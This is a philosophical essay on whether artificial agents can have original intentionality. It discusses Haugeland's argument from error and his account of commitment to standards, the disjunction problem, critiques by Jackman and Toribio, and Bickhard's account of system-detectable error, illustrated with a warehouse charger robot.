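# Original intentionality in artificial agents and the cost of being wrong about the world

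## What it would take for a machine's states to be about something in their own right

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything. Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland give these examples in their encyclopedia entry *Intentionality* (1987), which also explains why the property is odd. A cup can stand on a table only if there is a table, but a child can believe in Santa Claus, who does not exist. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but a man may hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will. Ordinary physical relations do not behave like this, so it is hard to see how a physical thing such as a brain or a computer could have states that are about anything.

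### Original and derived intentionality

Some things are about the world only because people use them that way. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who have heard of him use them, in a shared language, to talk about him. This kind of aboutness is derived, because something that already has intentionality confers it. Original intentionality is aboutness that nothing else confers. Some writers use the word "intrinsic" for much the same idea, as does *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on large language models.

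Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the distinction with an encyclopedia. A printed encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device people made for their own use. If someone put its contents into a computer and turned the index into a program that answered typed questions, a naive user might think there was somebody at the other end. But the program would still be a tool, and its one goal, answering correctly, would be a goal its makers gave it. A chess computer has the goal of beating its user rather than helping, but the same conclusion seems to apply. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but say it is not really an argument.

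Most philosophers had assumed that only mental states could have original intentionality. Haugeland introduced the distinction so that he could state this assumption, ask whether anyone could defend it, and look for alternatives, as he explained in an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006).

Haugeland first considered the machines of symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1950s to the mid-1980s, in which a computer manipulates symbols by rules that depend only on their form. *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) shows how little such rules determine what the symbols mean. It describes a system whose outputs are strings built from fifteen symbols, the ten digits and five arithmetical signs, and are nonsense on the usual reading. There are over a trillion ways to assign the fifteen usual meanings to the symbols. Most yield more nonsense,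 but one turns the outputs into true equations. That reading stands out to a person looking for sense, but nothing in the symbols themselves favours it. Haugeland did not think this ruled out a machine whose states have meaning of their own. Unlike a book, which does nothing with its sentences, a perfect robot would seem to act on its opinions, defend them and change them in the face of counter-evidence, which is some reason to call the opinions the robot's own.

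### The argument from error

Derived intentionality depends on original intentionality. If nothing had the original kind, nothing would be about anything, so the basic question is what makes the original kind possible. In his interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland turns this into a question about mistakes.

1. If a state is about a thing, there is a difference between its being right about that thing and its being wrong.
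2. This difference depends on the thing itself. Nobody's say-so settles it, and that includes the say-so of whoever is in the state.
3. Where nothing could count as failure, it is empty to call anything a success.
4. So states that could never misrepresent, that is, never present the world as being some way it is not, would not be about the world.
5. An account of original intentionality therefore has to explain how misrepresentation is possible. It cannot bring in an outside interpreter to supply the standard, because that would make the aboutness derived.

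The example of smoke shows why the third step is plausible. In one sense smoke means fire, but if there is no fire, the smoke didn't mean fire. The sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses cases like these to distinguish natural meaning, which cannot be false, from the kind of meaning that thoughts have.

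The argument requires that the components of thoughts be open to misuse, but not that every thought be fallible. Nobody can think "I exist" and be mistaken, yet that thought is still about something. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the same encyclopedia, gives the example of a concept whose extension is all and only cats, which would misrepresent a dog if someone applied it to a dog. This is widely accepted, and many philosophers hold that nothing is a genuine representation unless it could misrepresent.

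### The disjunction problem

Misrepresentation is hard to explain. Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs when there is a deer in front of it, and sometimes also when there is a cow in the distance. We could say that the state means "deer" and is sometimes wrong, or that it means "deer or distant cow" and is always right. Both readings fit the causal facts equally well. Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known name, the disjunction problem, in 1984. On the second reading the state is never wrong, so by the argument above it is not about anything.

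Counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light, short distance and a sober observer, is not enough to fix what a state means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal theories explains. If only deer cause the state in good light, perhaps it means "deer in good light". And even in perfect light the deer acts on the brain through an image on the retina, so the state might mean the image instead. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, treat how far along the causal chain the content lies as a separate problem, and they call the task of solving both problems at once "the hard problem". No solution is generally accepted, and the proposals tend to assume the notion of meaning they are meant to explain.

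People decide what an artifact's states are about. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988), who denies that even human beings have original intentionality, gives the example of the coin tester in an American drinks machine. It enters the same state when someone inserts a quarter or a good enough slug. Only the intentions of its designers, owners and users make it a quarter-detector rather than a slug-detector or a quarter-or-slug-detector. For some years Panama had a coin that such machines could not tell from a quarter. If someone had shipped the machine there and put it to work, the Panamanian coin would have become the right one and the American quarter the slug, although nothing inside the device had changed.

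### World models and the charger robot

Many machines now have internal states far richer than a coin tester's. Here, a world model means the internal states an agent uses to track and predict its surroundings, but usage varies. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, include tracking entities, capturing causal relationships and predicting consequences. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) focuses on predicting the next state from the current state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats understanding the present situation as primary and prediction as a means to it.

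There is good evidence that trained systems have such states. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to a wide enough range of simple goal-directed tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that its policy, the rule by which it selects actions, contains the information needed to simulate that environment. But tree rings also carry accurate information about a tree's age. The theorem concerns what an outsider could recover from a system, and does not address what would make an inaccuracy in it the system's own mistake.

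A battery-powered robot sweeps a warehouse at night. It uses its camera and the turning of its wheels to build a map of the floor, with a marker wherever its program detects a charger. When its battery runs low, it drives to the nearest marker. One evening it passes a white bin about the same height and width as a charger, and its program adds a marker to the map where there is no charger.

The engineers would call the marker a mistake. But the causal facts alone fit "charger or white bin" as well as "charger", and if only the engineers' intentions count against the first reading, the marker is wrong only by their standard, as with a coin tester. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask two useful questions about any artificial agent: whether it can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the criteria of success and failure come from the agent or from outside.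 For this robot, the answers depend on what happens as a result of the marker.

The robot may correct its map. When it reaches the bin and no current flows through its contacts, its program deletes the marker. This happens without an interpreter, so it could plausibly count as the robot registering an error. But it is a poor candidate for a cost, because deleting a false marker leaves the robot better placed than before, and an engineer wrote the rule that no current means no charger.

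The robot may instead run out of charge in the middle of an aisle. This looks most like what happens to an animal that goes to the wrong place for food. The likeness is imperfect, because the robot stays intact and works again once someone recharges it, whereas an animal that starves dies and its body decays. On the enactive view that Rafiee and Sutton want AI research to draw on, success and failure arise because a living thing must continually maintain its own organisation. The robot's battery sustains its activity but not its body, and it is unclear whether sustaining activity is enough.

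Meanwhile the owner pays for a technician and has a dirty floor. The robot's error caused both, but of the possible consequences, these most clearly fall on someone other than the robot. Similarly, a misprinted timetable can make a traveller miss a train, but nobody concludes that the timetable had anything to lose.

Finally, the engineers may retrain the robot, using the night's recordings to adjust its vision network until it can tell bins from chargers. The error then leads to a lasting change in the machine that made it. But a change is not necessarily a harm, and the engineers choose its direction. They may also install the adjusted network in every robot they have sold, including those that never encountered a bin, and it would be strange to say that the mistake had harmed them all. Someone who thinks states get their content from learning will still take retraining more seriously than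 the flat battery.

### Error, cost and care

The complaint that a machine has nothing at stake can express any of three claims about what it takes for an agent's states to be about the world in their own right:

- it must be possible for the agent to be in error;
- error must cost the agent something;
- the agent must care about being in error.

The argument from error supports only the claim about possibility. The claims about having something to lose and about caring need their own premises, because error, loss and caring can occur separately. A person who misremembers the colour of a stranger's hat loses nothing by it. A fruit tree that blossoms in a warm February loses its crop to the frost, but few people would say that the tree cares. Someone doing a crossword alone may care a good deal about getting it right and have nothing to lose, unless disappointment counts as a loss. In 1981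 Haugeland listed caring separately from original intentionality as something a computer might lack. But his description of it, that a system means nothing "unless it had a stake in what it was saying", combines having something to lose with caring about losing it.

Why would anyone go beyond possibility? The best reason lies in the disjunction problem.

White bins supply no current. If running flat is a loss to the robot, that loss makes its state mean "charger" rather than "charger or white bin", whatever the owner intends. The loss would then determine what the robot's state means, as the intentions of owners and users do for the coin tester.

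Under this proposal, a loss can distinguish two things only if they differ in how well they meet the agent's need. Any source of current at the right voltage would serve the robot as well as a charger, so the need alone cannot make the marker mean "charger" in particular. Some errors also cause no loss, such as a wrong count of the ceiling lights, so a defender has to say that aboutness depends on a general liability to loss rather than a loss from every error. Care could make finer distinctions, since an agent can care whether a thing is really a charger. But caring about that is already a state about chargers, so anyone who explains aboutness by care has to show that the explanation does not assume aboutness.

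### The main accounts

In his later work, Haugeland argues that an agent's states can be right or wrong about objects only if the agent commits itself to standards for those objects and takes responsibility for giving up the whole practice if it cannot maintain them. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing whom Haugeland influenced, argues that genuine judgment requires deference to the world, which means holding one's own way of dividing the world into objects accountable to the world itself. On accounts based on self-maintenance, a system that must act to stay in existence can be wrong in its own right, because acting on a false indication undermines the conditions it depends on.

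Function-based accounts, such as those of Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, do not require a system to care or to suffer any present harm from being wrong. On these accounts, a history of selection or learning fixes what a state is for, and the state misrepresents when it occurs without the condition it is supposed to correspond to. Existing machines can satisfy these accounts more easily than the others. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Grindrod has used Millikan's theory to argue that the words a language model produces have intentionality, because the model exploits a mapping between its internal states and the world. The same overview objects that, even if the theory is true, it leaves open whether the model performs the mapping intentionally, and so gives no reason to credit the model with a mind.

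## How commitment to standards lets perception be wrong about its objects

Haugeland's mature account of error appears in "Truth and Rule-Following", the concluding essay of his collection *Having Thought* (1998). Its central claim is that a perception can be wrong about a thing only if the perceiver holds things of that kind to standards and insists on those standards when perceptions conflict. *Authentic intentionality* (2002) argues that cognition presupposes intentionality, so if cognition is computation, computation must presuppose it too.

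### Why biology and social agreement fall short

Before he turns to commitment, Haugeland considers two simpler sources of correctness, one of which is biology. Evolution gave an animal's senses a function, and perhaps that function determines when the animal's states are correct. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, quotes his counterexample. A species of insect-eating bird evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not, and it has a mechanism for detecting and avoiding yellow ones. One day a healthy bird, in good light, refuses a yellow butterfly of a rare harmless kind, and another day it eats a rare poisonous orange one. Haugeland thinks there are no grounds for saying that the bird mistook the harmless butterfly for a poisonous one, or the poisonous one for a harmless one. It reacted to yellow and did not react to orange, as any normal bird of its species would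 in normal conditions, and nothing about it makes its reaction mean "poisonous" rather than "yellow".

A bird with a damaged eye might refuse a harmless orange butterfly, which is a failure in a clear biological sense, but the failure is a malfunction. Haugeland cannot find in biology a mistake by a bird in working order, though people in working order make mistakes all the time. Toribio gives the example of someone with nothing wrong with their eyes or brain who falls on the way out of the house because an optical illusion makes twelve steps look like ten.

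For Toribio, the bird is in much the same position as the person on the steps. Its species uses yellow as a sign of poison when foraging. If the bird eats the orange butterfly and dies, its foraging has failed even though no part of the bird malfunctioned, which is a reason to say it misrepresented the butterfly. But the bird made no error that it should have avoided. Joe, a trained logician, makes such an error when he asserts that St. Louis is larger than London, although he knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis. He had everything he needed to get this right, and anyone may ask him for his reasons. Toribio calls the bird's error "mindless misrepresentation" and Joe's "cognitive error".

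This weakens Haugeland's case. The argument from error requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and a biological account can meet this requirement if the poisoned bird has misrepresented something. Haugeland could answer that the bird's death does not show what the bird got wrong, because it would have died in the same way if its state had meant only "not yellow", which was true. Function-based theories have their own ways of choosing between the two readings, so the butterflies alone do not refute them.

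The other source is agreement. Where people greet each other by shaking hands, bowing is a mistake because everyone else shakes hands. Haugeland once relied on norms of this kind himself. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, traces his move away from an earlier view that located intentionality in shared social practices, above all in the use of language. But a whole community cannot be wrong about its own greetings, because if everyone took to bowing, bowing would be the greeting. This is harmless for greetings but a problem for beliefs about the world, since for centuries nearly everyone wrongly believed that the sun went round the earth.

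Temple presents Haugeland's response as parallel to Kant's reply to Hume. Hume treated thinking as a process that follows laws of nature like any other, and Kant replied that the norms of reason must be distinct from those laws. Haugeland accepts that thought is subject to norms, but distinguishes two kinds. Propriety is doing as one's community does, while objective correctness, or truth, depends on the object. A person can have one without the other.

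### Standards and skills

Haugeland builds his own account from the example of chess. The rules of chess govern what players may do, but they also determine what the pieces are. A rook is a piece that starts in a certain place and moves along ranks and files, whether it is made of wood or ivory or is a bottle top. Such rules are constitutive standards, which determine what is possible for the objects of a domain. These standards include more than any rulebook lists. Temple points out that nobody could play poker with cards that turned themselves over or spoke their values aloud. Poker cards therefore have to be silent, even though the rules for players do not mention talking cards.

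Players need two kinds of skill. Mundane skills let them recognise and handle the things in a domain, such as picking out a rook, moving it, and seeing that it has gone diagonally. Constitutive skills let them tell whether what they have recognised accords with the standards. If someone moves a rook diagonally, an onlooker with only mundane skills might take the piece for an oddly shaped bishop, or for a rook that moves strangely. Seeing that it is a rook and that a rook cannot move that way takes a constitutive skill. This skill is know-how and does not require being able to recite the rules. Temple compares it to the skill of a typical seven-year-old, who corrects younger children's grammar without an explicit grasp of the rules.

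The skills depend on each other. Someone who could not recognise rooks would have nothing to check against the standards, and without the standards there would be only bits of wood and no rooks to recognise.

Anyone can push a rook diagonally, and any player would recognise what had happened, but no such move exists in chess. Haugeland calls whatever the players could recognise *conceivable*, and whatever accords with the standards *possible*. The excluded zone is everything conceivable but not possible. A standard has to exclude something that people could recognise if it occurred, because otherwise no experience could ever conflict with it. "Deer do not turn into cows" meets this requirement, unlike "Every deer is a deer", because anyone who can recognise both animals could tell if a deer they had seen earlier was now a cow.

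### The deer and the cow

Haugeland thinks mundane skills cannot be wrong by themselves, and Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* illustrates why. Someone sees an animal across a field and recognises it as a deer, then sees it from close up and recognises it as a cow. These two findings alone don't rule out that the animal was a deer earlier and is a cow now. They conflict only if deer do not turn into cows.

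With a few more findings, the example becomes a small consistency check. Suppose it has snowed, and the observer finds that:

1. the animal is a deer (from 200 metres);
2. the animal is a cow (from 100 metres);
3. the animal is a cow (from 10 metres);
4. it has been the same animal all along, because the observer never looked away;
5. only one animal has been in the field, because there is a single trail of prints.

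The five findings could all be true if the standard didn't apply, but under the standard at least one must be false. There are three simple ways to make the rest consistent.

| Findings rejected | What must have happened | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cow looked like a deer from a distance | 1 finding |
| 2 and 3 | A deer looked like a cow twice, the second time from close up | 2 findings |
| 4 and 5 | A cow replaced the deer while the observer looked away, and the observer overlooked a second trail | 2 findings |

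Rejecting finding 4 alone is not enough, because a second animal would have left a second trail. The smallest change that works is to reject finding 1, so the observer concludes that the supposed deer was a cow. Haugeland says that the other findings "gang up on" the odd one, which they can do only because the standard connects them.

Counting findings is a simplification, because one look from ten metres is worth several from two hundred, and an observer needs to know that. But the result depends on the animal, since the observer chose to walk across the field but didn't choose to see a cow there. If a whole village had looked from the road and agreed that the animal was a deer, the same check would show that the village was wrong, which could not happen with a greeting the village had agreed on.

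The check also bears on the disjunction problem. If by "deer" the observer means "deer or distant cow", finding 1 is true after all. But the standard that deer do not turn into cows is then false, because a distant cow counts as a "deer" only until somebody walks up to it. Anyone who insists on the standard therefore cannot mean "deer or distant cow".

A craftier reading is "deer, or distant cow that nobody ever approaches". Nobody will ever watch one of those turn into a plain cow, so the standard about deer does not exclude this reading. A more general standard of Haugeland's might exclude it. He writes that people reject as unreal things that seem to differ in character depending on who looks at them or how, and on the crafty reading, whether a thing is a "deer" depends on whether anybody approaches it. A determined sceptic could reinterpret the words of that standard too. The reply shows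 that a network of standards rules out many more readings than a bare tendency to react to deer does, but not that it leaves only one.

### Why someone has to insist

The observer in the snow could instead have kept all five findings and dropped the standard, allowing that this deer might have turned into a cow. But if the observer drops a standard whenever findings conflict, no finding will ever count against another. Haugeland says that where people revise their skills casually, at the first sign of trouble, "all 'testing' is a farce". He thinks error requires commitment because somebody has to insist on the standard.

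Haugeland distinguishes this kind of commitment, which he calls existential, from the deontic commitment of obligation. A person who joins a club takes on duties that the other members recognise and can enforce, and these are deontic. Existential commitment is a person's own resolve, "a dedicated or even a devoted way of living", in a phrase that Temple quotes. Haugeland needs this resolve because if only their neighbours' expectations held people to a standard, the neighbours could agree to relax it whenever it became inconvenient. What counts as a deer would then depend on what the community accepts, as what counts as a greeting does.

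Holding animals to the standard means treating the animal as what settles whether a sighting was correct. Haugeland rejects the idea that the observer first makes the commitment and then gives the animal a power to overrule observers, because nobody ever had such a power to give.

An observer can also insist on a standard too much. One who blamed every apparent change from deer to cow on poor eyesight would never find out that the standard was wrong, even if animals changed species daily. So a committed observer has to be persistent but willing to stop. The usual response to a conflict is to look again. If conflicts keep occurring, the observer may try to improve the skill, perhaps by learning how cows look in poor light, or may alter the standards. If nothing works, the only option left is to give up sorting animals into deer and cows. Haugeland gives no rule for how long to persist at each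 stage, and I doubt a useful one exists.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher distinguish three levels of self-criticism and illustrate them with Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook as his memory. Otto goes to 11 East 53rd Street to visit the Museum of Modern Art, doesn't find it, telephones, and changes "East" to "West" in his notebook. Later he notices that what he writes when drunk tends to be wrong, so he changes how he takes notes. Finally, he develops a tremor that makes his handwriting illegible, and he abandons the notebook.

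The last step is weaker than what Haugeland has in mind. Otto gives up a tool because his hand shakes, and he has no reason to doubt that there are museums with addresses. Adams and Maher give a closer example. Copernicus knew that Ptolemy's astronomy could predict the positions of the heavenly bodies. They say he abandoned it because he came to think that its success was accidental and that it was a mistake to explain the sun, the moon and the planets in the same way.

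### From chess to science

Rooks never move diagonally in a proper game of chess because the players make sure they don't, but nobody makes sure that deer remain deer.

Three successive changes to chess narrow the gap. First, suppose that only trained observers can tell the pieces apart. Everyone in the room may mistake a bishop for a pawn and discover the error ten moves later, when they see a position that no legal game could reach. Next, suppose that the pieces move by themselves and people only watch. If a bishop that was on a white square turns up on a black one, either someone has misidentified a piece or a square, or this is not chess. Finally, suppose that nobody has told the observers that it is chess. They see shapes moving on a grid and have to work out what the pieces are and which moves are possible, and they may fail because there may be no game to find.

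Empirical inquiry resembles this last case. Haugeland uses *disclosure* for finding standards under which a domain makes sense, and *discovery* for finding things out within that domain. In chess, finding that a rook is indefensible is discovery, while finding the standards that make an indefensible rook possible is disclosure. Disclosure is an achievement because it can fail. The excluded zone is supposed to be empty but may turn out not to be.

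In his interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland says that scientists have a refined experimental practice, with skilled people and sophisticated equipment, and theoretical laws that are compatible with only some conceivable results. Their results can therefore conflict with their laws at any time. Haugeland thinks this risk makes the surviving results compelling, and that astrology and folklore lack credibility because they never run it.

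A scientist must care whether theory and observation agree, and work to resolve conflicts between them. Haugeland calls this ordinary responsibility. It drives most research and usually succeeds, but sometimes a conflict remains even after great effort, and the result is what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a crisis. Scientists who had only ordinary responsibility would go on repairing the failed theory indefinitely. A crisis therefore calls for authentic responsibility, which means facing the possibility that the whole theory and the practice around it will have to be given up. The term comes from Heidegger, for whom authenticity means owning one's life.

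An astronomer who abandons Ptolemy risks losing a practice, and with it a way of life. This is quite different from the harm of a flat battery or a poisonous meal, since the astronomer need not go hungry. Haugeland's account therefore depends mainly on care, because the loss matters only if the person cares about what might be lost.

Haugeland adds that authentic responsibility is necessary "at least sometimes and in some people". The qualification is sensible, since most people who think about electrons have never faced a crisis in physics. But if their thoughts are about electrons because a few physicists would be prepared to abandon the theory, their intentionality seems derived rather than original. Haugeland could say that original intentionality belongs to the practice as a whole and that everyone who takes part shares in it. He would then have to explain what taking part involves,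 and why a machine that physicists use every day does not take part.

### Computers and animals

The warehouse robot already performs something like the check in the snow. Its camera yields "charger here" and its contacts yield "no current", and its program treats these as incompatible and deletes the marker. On Haugeland's account, however, the robot has no stake in the rule that connects them. If the power failed throughout the building, it would drive from charger to charger and delete every marker on its map, whereas a person would soon doubt the rule that no current means no charger.

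A better program could include a test for power failures, but Haugeland's objection applies to computers more generally. He tells Pagondiotis that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, whereas a computer must execute its highest-priority program as long as the code is well-formed. He calls it "absurd, and even vile" to suggest that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule. In his view, such a person is taking responsibility and deciding who to be, which is not a matter of following rules.

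That expresses a conviction more than it gives an argument, and something Haugeland says earlier in the same interview counts against it. John Searle imagined answering questions in Chinese by following English instructions, without understanding any Chinese, and concluded that a computer running such a program would not understand Chinese either. Haugeland replies that Searle is playing the part of the processor, and nobody ever suggested that the processor would understand Chinese. The hope was that the whole system would. Similarly, the processor's inability to refuse an instruction does not show that the whole system cannot refuse anything, since people can refuse on grounds of conscience even though their neurons cannot.

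Animals fall short for another reason. Temple, who develops Haugeland's view, grants them mundane skills, including socially learned ones, but holds that an animal cannot recognise that two of its skills conflict and ask which is mistaken. If the skills prompt different actions, the animal may hesitate, but it can only act on one or neither. When a chimpanzee punishes another for breaking a social norm, Temple counts this as a conflict between two animals rather than between two skills, though the chimpanzee might seem to be enforcing a standard. The evidence is about behaviour, and one could reasonably ask what behaviour would show that an animal had recognised a conflict between its own findings. Going back for a second look might be some evidence of this.

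Both denials depend on what commitment is, which leaves Haugeland with a dilemma. If commitment to a standard is only a disposition to reject findings that conflict with it, and to change the standard after enough failures, an engineer could build a machine with that disposition. If commitment is more than that, it seems to include caring whether the thing in the field is really a deer, which is already a state about deer.

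Haugeland's best reply is that neither commitment nor the ability to think about objects comes first. He describes commitment to chess as an "involved insistent way of responding and playing", which is closer to a skill than to a belief about chess pieces. People acquire the skills, the insistence and the ability to think about the objects together, much as children learn to play a game before they can say what its rules are. This avoids an obvious circle, but it means that the account describes what a creature with original intentionality is like without explaining how original intentionality arises from states that are about nothing.

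### Cats that turn out to be robots

Jackman accepts that error requires both kinds of skill, but objects to the special status Haugeland gives to standards. In the check above, findings could conflict with one another, and the observer could reject any of them, but the standard itself could not turn out to be false. Haugeland allows people to change their standards, but says that this "is to change the game itself". That is true of chess. If people let rooks move diagonally, they are playing a different game, and they were not wrong about rooks before.

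Haugeland's view seems to be wrong about cats. Hilary Putnam imagined a discovery that all the things people call cats have always been robots. If being an animal is a constitutive standard for cats, then on Haugeland's view the discovery would show that there are no cats and never were. Jackman thinks it would show that cats are not animals, and that people had been wrong about them. Something similar actually happened with lilies, which turned out not to be a natural kind but still exist.

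Belief raises a similar problem. Haugeland suggests that rationality is a constitutive standard for beliefs, just as moving along ranks and files is for rooks. If so, then strictly speaking nobody can have irrational beliefs, yet nearly everyone has some beliefs that contradict each other.

The most important consequence for a theory of error concerns people whose standards fail altogether. If the standards of Aristotle's now-abandoned physics defined its objects, and nothing in the world met them, then on Jackman's reading the Aristotelians were describing an elaborate fantasy. They were not wrong about falling stones, because they were not talking about them. An account meant to explain how people can be wrong about the world would then not count some of the largest mistakes in history as mistakes about anything.

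Haugeland's defenders can answer that Jackman has picked the wrong standards. Perhaps "cats are animals" is an ordinary belief about cats, and the standards that constitute them are more general, such as that they persist through time and keep the same character whoever is looking. Robot cats would meet these standards, and so would falling stones, whatever Aristotle believed about why they fall. This is a good answer for cats and stones, but it needs a way to tell which beliefs are constitutive. If the only test is whether people would still say "cat" after discovering that cats are robots, then the standards do not explain what people are talking about. Physicists have also revised some very general assumptions about physical things, including that one thing cannot act on another at a distance.

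It is probably better to give up the standard's special status, as Jackman recommends, and treat it as one more thing that the observer might reject. In the snow-covered field this would make almost no difference. "Deer do not turn into cows" fits everything that people have seen of deer and cows, so rejecting it would conflict with far more evidence than rejecting one glimpse from 200 metres. Errors are still possible, and conflicts between findings still reveal them. But commitment becomes a matter of how much evidence a person requires before giving up a general belief, and authentic responsibility becomes the extreme case of ordinary responsibility, not a separate kind. This version requires less of an agent than Haugeland did, and he would have thought that it left out the person who has to decide.

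### Whether games and greetings are different in kind

Jackman complains that Haugeland treats science too much like a game. The account can also be attacked from the other side, because games are themselves open to empirical failure. The former world chess champion Bobby Fischer proposed shuffling the starting positions of the pieces on the back row so that players could no longer rely on memorised openings. Nobody had broken the rules, and the pieces moved as rooks and bishops should. If Fischer was right, chess had still stopped being the contest of skill that people took it to be, and agreement among the players could not make it one.

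Haugeland calls greetings and dance steps "merely instituted", because what they are depends only on agreement. If even chess can fail in this way, perhaps no practice is merely instituted. Greetings seem to support this, since a community may believe that its greeting puts strangers at ease when it frightens them, or may keep shaking hands during an epidemic.

Haugeland can reply that the community settles what counts as a greeting but may be wrong about how well the greeting works. Likewise, grandmasters could all be mistaken about whether chess still tests skill, but not about which moves are legal. This preserves his contrast only for a narrow class of facts. But by 2006 he accepted something close to the objection, since he tells Pagondiotis that the world eventually tests institutions too, and even people's views about what is worth striving for.

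This concession weakens Haugeland's argument against social accounts of correctness, which he rejected because a whole community cannot be wrong about its own practices. If real practices can fail in ways that none of their participants have noticed, a social account that included those failures could allow for collective error. His example of everybody taking to bowing does not refute such an account, which differs from the one about greetings.

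### Applying the account to itself

People can observe rooks, deer and electrons, directly or with instruments. But "thought about objects requires commitment to standards" is itself a thought about thought, and it is not obvious what would count as an observation here, or what observation could fall in the excluded zone. If none could, then by Haugeland's own criterion the claim is not about anything.

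One response is to restrict the account to thought about empirical things and let philosophical reflection work in some other way. But then at least one kind of thought is about something without commitment to standards, and critics will ask why other kinds could not be too.

Haugeland's account is better treated as a theory that could itself be wrong. It covers practices such as chess, astronomy and foraging, and it yields judgments about particular cases, for example that a chess player has misread the board or that a bird has only reacted to yellow. It rules out any creature or machine that is plainly capable of being wrong about things but is committed to nothing. Philosophers could recognise such a case, and some believe they already have, in the poisoned bird. Haugeland's defenders may reply that the bird is not really wrong. They can reasonably say this once or twice, but if they said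 it about every candidate, like an observer who blames everything on poor eyesight, no case could count against the account.

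## How the need to stay in existence lets a system detect its own errors

The poisoned bird may have been wrong about its butterfly even though it did not hold butterflies to any standard. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University, thinks that even a bacterium can be wrong about its surroundings, because it has to act to stay in existence and its actions can fail. He also wants to explain how states that are about something arose, which Haugeland left unexplained. The universe once contained no such states and now contains many, so they must have arisen from states that were not about anything.

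### Codes and what they borrow

Most theories of representation start from a correspondence between a state in the head and something outside it, which causes the state, varies with it or shares its structure. In *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard objects that these theories treat every representation as a code, and that codes only borrow their content. In Morse code, three dots stand for "s", but only to people who already know the dots, the letter and the rule that connects them. If every representation were a code, none would have content of its own for the others to borrow.

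A causal theorist will answer that nerves need no codebook, because nature connects their activity to the world. Bickhard replies with the example of a neutrino detector at the bottom of a mine. Its count is naturally connected to fusion in the sun, but physicists can use it to learn about the sun only because they already know about neutrinos, fusion and how the two are related. He thinks activity in the optic nerve could likewise inform only someone who already knew what it was connected to. There is also the problem of which cause in the chain the activity represents, since the causes of a signal from a table run back through the trees that supplied the wood to the Big Bang.

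The neutrino example shows that physicists need knowledge to use the count as a sign. It does not refute causal theorists, who claim that a nerve signal can be about something without anybody using it as a sign. Bickhard therefore needs a reason why content has to be available to the system that has it.

### Errors a system can register

System-detectable error is error that a system can register and act on without an outside interpreter, even if it does so unreliably. Animals learn from their mistakes, and a creature that could never register a mistake could not learn or correct its behaviour. Bickhard therefore rejects any theory on which organisms cannot detect their own errors.

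He thinks this refutes his main rivals. For Millikan and Dretske, content depends on a history of selection or learning, which a frog cannot consult. Even if the frog knew what its state was supposed to represent, to detect an error it would have to compare that with what was really there, and this would require another representation of the same thing. Sceptics have long used this point to argue that nobody can check their own beliefs against the world.

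In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard proposes that a system compare the expected and actual outcomes of its actions internally. A robot's program needs only a pointer (a memory address) to a routine that carries out an action, and another to an internal state in which the action should end. Neither pointer represents anything. If the robot acts and ends up in a different state, the program's indication of where the action would end was false, and the robot can register that.

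Such an indication is nevertheless about the surroundings, because they help to determine how the action ends. Bickhard calls the conditions an activity needs in order to succeed its functional presuppositions, and *Levels of Representationality* gives the example of a thermostat. It can hold a room at 20 degrees only if heat does not escape faster than the furnace supplies it, and if the temperature does not swing faster than the switch can follow. Both conditions are facts about the circumstances in which the device works, and neither is encoded in it. If someone opens all the windows in January, the first condition no longer holds, but the thermostat just keeps the furnace on.

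A slightly better heating controller runs a gas furnace and switches to an electric heater if the room has not warmed by one degree within an hour. This controller has an action, an indicated outcome and a response to failure. In *Levels of Representationality*, Bickhard allows goals to be as simple as switches with set points, and requires only that information about failure be available to the system. The controller seems to meet these conditions. Either some heating controllers can be wrong about houses in their own right, or the account needs a further condition.

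The argument from learning also has a gap. To learn from pressing a lever and getting no food, a rat needs a signal that no food has come, but it does not need access to whatever makes its inner state about the lever. Millikan could say that history determines what the state is about and that the missing food corrects the rat's behaviour. So the argument shows that learners must be able to detect failure, but not that content consists in what they can detect. To show that, Bickhard needs the further premise that a state is right or wrong *for* a system only if the system could, at least sometimes, find out which it is. This premise will appeal to anyone who wants an account of original intentionality, but the argument from error does not establish it.

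### Flames and bacteria

Bickhard adds the idea of self-maintenance, starting from thermodynamics. An atom can persist in isolation and stays as it is until something hits it hard enough. A candle flame, however, is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which no further change would occur. It lasts only as long as fuel and oxygen flow in, so it goes out in a sealed jar. The flame helps maintain this flow, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax and sets up a current of air that brings fresh oxygen and carries away the waste.

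Bickhard says that whatever helps such a process to continue serves a function for it. Functions are therefore relative to a system, and a parasite's heartbeat serves the parasite while harming its host. They also depend on what the system is doing now, not on its past. Suppose a lion formed by chance, identical, molecule for molecule, to a lion in a zoo. If functions came from evolutionary history, its heart would have none, even though it pumped blood exactly as the zoo lion's does. Bickhard thinks a property that makes so little difference to what happens cannot determine whether a heart works well or badly. On his view, a machine could have functions of its own on the day it was built.

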